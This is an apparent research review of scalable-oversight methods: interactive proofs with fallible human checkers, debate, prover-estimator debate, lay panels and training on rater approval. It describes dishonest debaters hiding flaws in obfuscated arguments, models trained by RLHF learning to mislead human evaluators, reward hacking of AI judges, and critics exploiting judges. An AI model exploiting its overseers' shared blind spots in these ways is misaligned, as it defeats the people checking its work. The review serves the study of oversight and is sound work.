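In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier by answering questions, some of which the verifier picks at random. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two cards that look identical to him, and a woman claims that one is red and the other green. He puts the cards behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. She will always know if she can see a difference in colour, but if the cards are the same colour she has to guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. Ten right answers in a row would therefore give the judge good evidence of a difference he can't see.

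Computer scientists want such a procedure to be *sound* and *complete*. It is sound if a false claim rarely passes, whatever the prover does, and complete if a true claim from an honest prover usually passes.

In the classical theory, the verifier is a computer program that never makes a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces it with a fallible person. The paper's main example is an organiser checking an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before talking to the system, the organiser lists every requirement, for instance that Lee's two talks don't overlap. The organiser then picks requirements at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Only this comparison counts as evidence, however cleverly the system argues.

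Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the person performs a check correctly. Then a false claim passes each check with probability at most

1 − c × (1 − q).

The reviewer rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once it has passed enough checks to bring the product of these probabilities below a chosen level, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits the chance of accepting a false claim, even if the system adapts its answers to everything the reviewer has asked. A true claim passes n checks with probability at least (a × c)^n, where a is the lowest chance that the system gives an adequate answer. Each additional check therefore makes both false and true claims less likely to be accepted.

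### A schedule with 1,000 requirements

Suppose a schedule has 1,000 requirements, and that if a claim about it is false, the schedule breaks at least 100 of them. One random check then misses the problem at most 90% of the time, and 29 checks all miss it at most 0.9^29 = 4.7% of the time. If reviewers never made mistakes, 29 checks would keep false acceptance below 5%. The same would be true of a schedule with a million requirements if at least a tenth of them were broken.

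Suppose each reviewer misjudges 1% of items, whether sound or broken. A sound schedule then passes only about 75% of the time, because any of its 29 checks could produce a false alarm. Having three independent reviewers vote on each item fixes this, because two of them rarely make the same mistake.

| 29 random checks | Sound schedule passes | Schedule with 100 broken requirements passes | Schedule with one broken requirement passes |
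|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who make no mistakes | 100% | 4.7% | 97% |
| One reviewer per item, wrong 1% of the time | 75% | 3.6% | 73% |
| Majority of three such reviewers | 99% | 4.7% | 96% |

Having three reviewers check every item takes 87 judgements. A practical way to reduce that number is to have one person check each item and call in two others only when that person reports a problem. The schedule fails only if at least one of the two agrees, so a single mistaken objection can't decide the verdict. A sound schedule still passes 99% of the time and takes about 30 judgements on average, while one with 100 broken requirements passes about 5% of the time.

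Both arrangements need the reviewers to make mistakes independently. If 1% of sound items look broken to everyone, perhaps because the records use two time zones, all three reviewers will wrongly flag those items and the schedule will again pass only 75% of the time.

Smaller checks aren't always better than one big one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a claimed product of two 20-by-20 matrices. A person can redo the whole multiplication or run a quick test devised by Rusins Freivalds, which multiplies both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and catches a wrong product at least half the time. They wanted to accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of correct ones. Five quick tests met both targets (3.3% and 8.9%), while redoing the multiplication had a false acceptance rate of up to 6.2%, since a person who makes a mistake might approve a wrong product.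 But these figures depend on assumptions about how much material a person can keep in mind. When they assumed the full multiplication was half as demanding, it met both targets too.

Nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform such checks. In simulations, one AI model questioned another, but the questioner chose its own challenges instead of drawing them at random. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Asking questions didn't help once the material was too difficult for the questioner, which is the situation laypeople are in. Random checks against fixed records avoid this problem, but only for claims that come with such records.

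A checkable claim can also mislead a group if nobody checks it. Oregon's casino panel, for example, trusted a wrong figure that it could have looked up.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

The main weakness of random checks is that they usually miss rare errors, as the last column of the table shows. If only one of the 1,000 requirements is broken, 29 checks have about a 3% chance of finding it. With one reviewer per item, a schedule with one conflict passes almost as often as a sound one (73% compared with 75%).

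Reviewers would have to check 950 of the 1,000 requirements to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict, so they might as well check them all. But if one fallible reviewer checked each requirement, a sound schedule would almost never pass. Passing a sound schedule 99% of the time would require a majority vote among five reviewers on each requirement, or 5,000 judgements in total.

A claim about a schedule can be split this way, but an AI system's argument may have far too many steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI system can reach its answer in a fairly short computation, a version that people could check may be too long for the system to write out.

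Debate should help here, because a second AI system can look for the flaw and show it to the judge. But *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater defeats this by building a large argument that has a flaw somewhere, but neither side knows where.

A simple example uses a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't find its factors, and no one knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and says none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows at least one interval must contain a factor but can't tell which. If the judge picks an interval to examine, the debater divides it into ten smaller ones. Almost every small interval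 the judge could inspect will contain no factors.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they found the same tactic in debates between people about physics problems, such as what happens to a ball on a string. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant subclaim with about an even chance of being true and builds on it. After ten such subclaims, at least one is almost certainly false, but each sounds reasonable, and the opponent can only say that any of them might be wrong.

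A judge can't solve this by distrusting all long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. In one honest physics argument, the debaters had written out about 30 steps and were less than halfway through. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step. A dishonest opponent could also claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. The schedule with at least 100 broken requirements was of the second kind.

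Newer work on single-prover methods relies on similar conditions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a method in which one AI system, with no opposing debater, proves to an efficient program that its answer is correct, and the program consults a person. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), such proofs are possible when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the person's answers were wrong, or when those answers follow a certain algebraic pattern. People's judgements about ordinary subjects are unlikely to follow such a pattern, so the first condition matters more in practice.

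### Making the prover find the mistake

In ordinary debate, the honest opponent has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover must then pick one of these estimates and say whether it is too high or too low.

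Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified version with only one round, the prover says that one estimate is too low. If that subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.1, the distance between 90% and 100%. If it is false, the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

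An honest prover who knows all ten subclaims are true gains 0.1 every time. So a dishonest prover can no longer benefit from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

In the full method, which has several rounds, the subclaim the prover picks in one round becomes the claim to divide in the next. The prover earns points by correctly predicting how the estimator's new estimates will disagree with the old one. A person judges only the small question left at the end.

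Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this method. An honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover can answer all of its own subclaims correctly and its argument is *stable*. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover and keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated or unstable.

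An argument is stable if a low error rate in its subclaims leads to only a low error rate in its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ. The researchers give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, which gives ρ = 4 however many studies there are. A mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100. If each step is wrong 1% of the time, and no two are wrong at once, the proof is always wrong.

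The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't tell them from obfuscated ones. This makes it cautious but of little use for long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. The researchers suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and reserving their method for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee has other limits. It covers average performance over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The limit on the estimator's computing power also grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. And the proof shows that a good estimator exists without providing a practical way to build one, since the construction uses the true answers. Training would have to find it by other means. (A revision in July 2026 also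 corrected an error in the original main theorem, which had used a faulty definition of stability.)

For lay panels, the most important assumption is that the person's final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes in that answer but need a claim that divides into clear requirements. Neither result shows what happens when laypeople judge the steps of an argument written in ordinary language.

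### Laypeople judging one step each

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with claims about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

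Each judge saw only one step. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and the panel accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid. The 49 arguments averaged about four steps each, and 25 of the main claims were false.

At its best setting, the panel judged 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%.

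Even 69% is optimistic, because the researchers chose the rule for combining the judgements after seeing the answers. The rule set which judgement to use for each step (the lowest, the median or something in between) and how high it had to be. With the median and a minimum of 75% confidence, the panel would have scored 55%. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that small changes to the rule changed many verdicts.

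Requiring every step to pass also makes modest error rates compound. If judges approve each sound step about 81% of the time, independently of the other steps, they will approve all the steps of a typical argument only about 42% of the time, which is the share of true claims the panel accepted in its best result.

When the panel accepted a false claim, it was usually because judges overlooked missing evidence. Ought looked closely at nine such cases under one setting and found this problem in eight. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic view of history. The second expert could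 use only quotations, and so could not tell the judges that evidence was missing.

The experiment's design partly explains that weakness. Letting the second expert explain the gap might have helped, much as a clear explanation helped some mock jurors recognise a flaw. The experiment is also small and old, and the judges had only brief training. But they were judging claims about film reviews, which laypeople can easily read. With a technical subject, laypeople would have the same trouble noticing omissions and would also have to understand the material.

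A correct verdict on a flawed argument doesn't prove that the judge found the flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most tests of oversight methods score only the verdict. Some of the expert-annotated solutions in their collection are right that a computer program has an error but wrong about what it is. A judge who rejects claims for mistaken reasons like these may do well on one test and badly on the next set of claims. When each person judges one step, researchers can at least see which step a judge objected to.

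### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Another way to divide the work is by subject. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such answers, even if no specialist can solve the whole problem.

Suppose a question has K possible answers, at least three, with one specialist for each. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the one in that person's field. If the specialist says no, this rules out one option. Let q̂ now stand for the share of such questions on which the AI system avoided the ruled-out option. The system's estimated accuracy is

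(K − 1) × q̂ − (K − 2).

The formula works because a correct answer never matches the option that the specialist ruled out, while one in every K − 1 wrong answers does. With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The other 30% of its answers are wrong, and a third of those match the ruled-out option, which is 10% of all its answers.

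A ruled-out option carries less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more ruled-out options to reach the same precision. Matching one correct answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question and A is the system's accuracy. That is about four when there are four options and the system is 70% accurate, but 71 when there are 16 options and it is 20% accurate.

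On three standard exams, the estimates of one OpenAI model's accuracy were within about two to four percentage points of its score on the full answer key, when there were enough ruled-out options to match the precision of ordinary answers. In a harder test, the model had to identify which of 16 industries a Japanese financial report came from. On a small set of these reports, its estimated accuracy was 19% using ordinary answers and 11% using ruled-out options, the latter with a standard error of 16 points. Combining both kinds of answer usually gave steadier estimates than using either alone. The researchers also used ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones.

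Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the right answer was never ruled out. Specialists would sometimes rule it out, and the formula multiplies any error in q̂ by K − 1. If the specialist for the correct answer wrongly ruled it out 10% of the time, a system that is 70% accurate on four-option questions would appear to be about 64% accurate.

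The method also measures how often a system is right overall, which helps people decide how far to trust the system but doesn't show a panel whether the one claim it has to judge is right. It needs a list of possible answers that includes the correct one, and an original scientific idea doesn't come with such a list.

### Easy and hard checks in 2026

Some of the most impressive AI results of 2026 are easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, and says that if a certain quantity calculated from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can reverse it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable. He noted that it is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search. To check a counterexample,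 one calculates the quantity to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then shows that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means that nothing can reverse it. Someone with no training in the subject could do this with algebra software, but would have to take a mathematician's word that these two calculations settle the question.

Software can check every step of a long proof. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, it included a version for the proof checker Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. That takes expertise, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

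Many scientific answers have no formal version. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right. Several of its answers at first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, which turned out to contain the errors. A lay panel that correctly accepted those answers would at first have scored badly. Still, a calculation has definite steps, so experts who disagree about the result can look for the first line where their working differs.

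Choosing between research plans is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one scored below it. The answer key was only the experts' opinion, and no calculation or list of requirements would show whether they were right.

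### The parts that still need judgement

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and *fuzzy* if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. The difficult fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

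Splitting a fuzzy task often produces smaller fuzzy tasks. Suppose a panel has to decide whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing aims of its own. One smaller question might be how much an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model reveals about the new one. Experts may disagree about that, and checking the experiment's code or arithmetic won't settle the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

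Panels also have to combine the results of their checks. This was simple for the schedule, where one confirmed conflict was enough to reject it. A safety assessment may combine many studies that each provide some evidence against danger, and its conclusion depends on how much their weaknesses overlap. Suppose each of ten studies would miss a dangerous system one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten will miss it once in ten billion times. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and none of them works when it is false, they will all miss the danger at least 5% of the time. Judges who each check one study could correctly approve all ten without anyone noticing the shared assumption.

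Bowkis and colleagues say existing oversight methods don't handle such shared uncertainty well. They mention diagrams from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which would at least give a panel something specific to question. A panel could also ask an AI system to pick out the few studies that matter most. That would make the evidence easier to combine, but the panel would depend on the system's judgement about what to leave out.

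## What happens when an AI system is trained on the judges' approval?

Developers use raters' scores to change the AI model they rate, whereas a juror's verdict has no effect on the next expert who testifies. If the raters share a weakness, training can push the model towards wrong answers that exploit it, and adding more raters makes this more likely. A 2024 experiment with human evaluators found this effect, but researchers have tested the main remedies almost entirely with AI judges.

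### How ratings become a training signal

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which has three steps. First, people rate a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers then train a second AI model, the *reward model*, on those ratings to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people preferred. Finally, they train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Having people score every answer in this last step would be too expensive.

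The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, a rater prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the Elo formula from chess on a different scale. If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, A's score must exceed B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible.

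The ratings typically come from individuals working under a time limit, not from panels. On Chatbot Arena, a public website whose data many developers use, one visitor asks a question, sees answers from two models and picks the one they think is better. Because only one person rates each pair, the data can't show disagreement about that pair. Disagreement appears only when people make opposite choices about similar pairs, and the reward model then gives the answers in such pairs closer scores.

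The reward model therefore works like a very large panel that votes on kinds of answer. Random errors average out, since one careless choice hardly matters among thousands. But if most raters prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will score that kind highly. Minority objections get no extra weight, so if one rater in ten spots a real flaw, the answer loses only a little of its score.

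### Selecting for shared errors

Suppose a model can give 100 different answers to a question, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. Suppose also that 80% of raters would approve each correct answer and 90% would approve each wrong one. A large panel that took a majority vote on each answer would accept all 100, so 90% of the answers it accepted would be correct.

The result is very different if the developer uses the same ratings to pick the single answer with the highest approval:

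| Raters per answer | Chance that the top-rated answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 30 | 70% |
| 100 | 99% |

These figures assume that raters err independently and that the developer breaks ties at random. With few raters, the top-rated answer depends largely on chance, and it is likely to be correct because most of the candidates are. As more raters are added, chance averages out and the wrong answers' ten-point advantage determines which answer comes first.

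Training is more gradual than picking one winner, but it can have the same result. Suppose each round of training raises the model's chance of giving an answer in proportion to that answer's approval rate. Wrong answers make up 10% of its output at first, 27% after ten rounds, 54% after 20 and 98% after 50. Approval, which the developer can see, rises from 81% to 90%. Meanwhile, an individual rater's accuracy falls from 73% to 12%, although the raters haven't changed. Testing the raters before training would have revealed very little about their accuracy afterwards.

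Even raters who are good at telling correct answers from wrong ones can reward a wrong answer. Suppose they approve nine of ten wrong answers only 40% of the time, but the tenth 95% of the time. They approve correct answers far more often than wrong ones on average, yet selecting answers by approval will still favour the tenth. Courts and fact-checking crowds mostly judge claims that were not selected by testing them on the same judges, so their average accuracy is a reasonable guide to how well they will do, but when a system is trained on judges' approval, the judges' worst mistakes matter more.

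None of this would happen if the most convincing answers were correct. If 95% of raters approved each correct answer and at most 90% approved any wrong one, adding raters would make a correct choice more likely. It takes an experiment to find out how often a wrong answer wins more approval than the correct ones.

### A test with people

Wen and colleagues used ordinary methods to train two small open models, one that answered two-option questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The researchers did not tell either group whether an output came from before or after training.

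For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other to people's judgements of similar answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated more strongly with the students' verdicts (0.59) than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

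| | Questions, general preferences | Questions, judgements of similar answers | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors afterwards | 76% | 71% | 90% |

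The models' correctness barely improved. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be explained by a change in which questions it got wrong. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval, not from training in general.

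Each evaluator worked alone, but we can estimate from their error rates how a panel would do. Suppose 11 evaluators err independently and all items are equally hard. If each accepts 41.0% of wrong answers, as before training, a majority would accept 27%. If each accepts 65.1%, as after training, a majority would accept 85%. Voting would therefore increase false acceptances after training, because the individual rate is above 50%. For the programs, the majority's rate would rise from 7% to 44%.

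The model was trained on ratings from anonymous visitors to a website, but it misled a separate group of evaluators. These were freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. If a developer hired new raters to check such a model, it might well mislead them too.

The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a few minutes is not long to check a program. A more capable model may give more correct answers, but it may also be better at defending wrong ones. Later work has mostly examined training with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied models that learn from their own verdicts without an answer key. This method assumes that a model's verdict on an answer depends on whether the answer is correct, and Zhou found that the assumption fails.

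Bowkis and colleagues conclude that direct training on human feedback is not enough for research tasks that people can't judge well. Developers could train a model on easier tasks that people can judge and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to the harder ones, but they would have no direct way to check whether it had. The alternative is to improve the judgements used in training.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

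In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asks how a debate could stay reliable if the judges make systematic errors and nobody knows on which questions. His proposal is purely theoretical and assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions.

One AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may also overwrite the human judge's answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human answers being right. This resembles the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, where a few wrong subclaims must not overturn the conclusion.

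Irving points out that the result depends on which questions count towards ε. The selection problem applies to questions as well as answers. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained against them could learn to ask those questions more often. If half of the debaters' questions came from that 1%, the judges would be wrong half the time.

A reader of the post raised another difficulty. Suppose there are a million possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite 10,000 answers. If a true claim depends on only 50 of those answers, he can overwrite them all, and Alice can't win. A large ε blocks many true claims, but a small one may not cover the errors people actually make. When another reader asked how to choose ε without ground truth, Irving suggested having larger teams of experts answer some questions more carefully. Developers could also raise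 ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly, though Irving admits this is not ideal.

Debate cannot fix every error in human judgement, no matter how well training goes. Irving describes debate as a shortcut for a much larger process of consulting people. If people are systematically biased, even the full process could give an unsafe answer.

### Training by debate

Debate might improve the training signal more directly by exposing mistakes that the judge would otherwise reward. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training debaters through self-play made judges more accurate. Earlier attempts had found no significant improvement.

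In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate gives more accurate verdicts to train on than open consultancy does, though they did not train a model on the verdicts. In the debates, a stronger AI model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the answer was correct.

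Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, false acceptances fell by between 7.3 and 10.0 percentage points while false rejections hardly changed, so the judges became better at detecting wrong answers, not just more doubtful. In the other two, debate made no significant difference. The critics there were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that debate would need a critic who can tell right from wrong better than the judge, and a judge who checks the critic's claims. A capable critic would easily meet the first condition with a lay judge, because it knows more, but the lay judge might have trouble checking its claims.

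Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold a reward. This seems to understate the harm of false rejections. In the example with 100 answers, the wrong answers came out ahead of the correct ones partly because raters rejected a fifth of the correct ones.

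In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and did not change during training. In the simpler version of the training, the judge was given only the solution. In the debate version, it was also given a critique, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. For both versions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. They also trained a third version on the correct answers for comparison.

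| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | With more training |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy held steady |

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, much as in the example. The researchers averaged eight verdicts on each solution, which amounts to using a panel of eight identical judges. Averaging reduced random errors but not the errors all eight shared.

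The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the correct answers. It also kept accuracy from declining later in training, which was more useful because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training then.

The model learned to exploit the AI judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. This is worrying because people usually give their ratings as comparisons, although they may not share the AI judge's weaknesses in comparing mathematics solutions. Critics that did not train alongside the model didn't help either.

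The critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, they won almost every debate and the model's accuracy collapsed, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think judges will usually be exploited this way unless the rules restrain the debaters, but a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

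Another test made the judge much weaker by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The model exploited this judge sooner, even with a critic. When the model was allowed to answer the critique, accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from further rebuttals. More debate may therefore help most when the judge is weak, which is encouraging for laypeople. But the weakened judge was still an AI model similar in design to the one being trained, and Carro's experiments found that people and AI models can react to a debate in opposite ways.

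People may rate few of the answers in this kind of training. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), far too much for a person to read quickly. They expect the current generation of AI models to judge the next, while people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. They also suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. An audit by laypeople would be a useful check only if they could recognise errors the AI judge had missed.

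### Would a diverse jury be harder to fool?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as described by Carro and colleagues, argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and that a jury whose members have different weaknesses might reduce this risk. They also predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share the same biases.

Diversity among judges could make a system much less likely to be rewarded for wrong answers. Suppose each group of judges would accept one in ten of the wrong answers a system tries, and the system earns a reward only if every group on the panel accepts. If three groups' errors were unrelated, all three would accept only one wrong answer in 1,000.

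| Wrong answers the system tries | Chance that one succeeds: three groups with the same errors | Chance that one succeeds: three groups with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100% | Almost 100% |

In this model, unrelated errors make the search about a hundred times longer, but training can involve a very long search. If some wrong answers would fool every group, a system that keeps searching will eventually find one. Requiring every group's approval also means rejecting more correct answers, because each group will reject some. If each of the three groups independently accepted 80% of correct answers, all three would accept only 51% of them.

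The members of a group probably share many of the errors that matter here. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five weaknesses in human supervision, including biased judgement, limited attention and too little expertise to verify an answer. Diversity can help with biases that differ between people, but laypeople of different ages, countries and political views may be equally unable to find an error in a proof.

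AI juries have the same limit. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten three-member juries from its five best small AI judges. The most accurate jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro's mixed panels of seven AI judges gained from discussion, but the debaters argued for statements that the researchers had assigned, so they weren't searching for claims that would fool the panel. The results show how mixed panels perform on average but don't test them against a system trained on their verdicts.

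In 2025, researchers still didn't know whether pooling human ratings improves training. The Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million, asked that year for studies of this question, and of whether raters should discuss answers before rating them and whether confident ratings should count for more. A direct test would use problems with known answers to train two copies of a model, one on ratings from similar people and the other on ratings from people with different knowledge. Researchers could then show each model's wrong answers to both panels and to a third group that had rated nothing before, and compare how many each group accepted.
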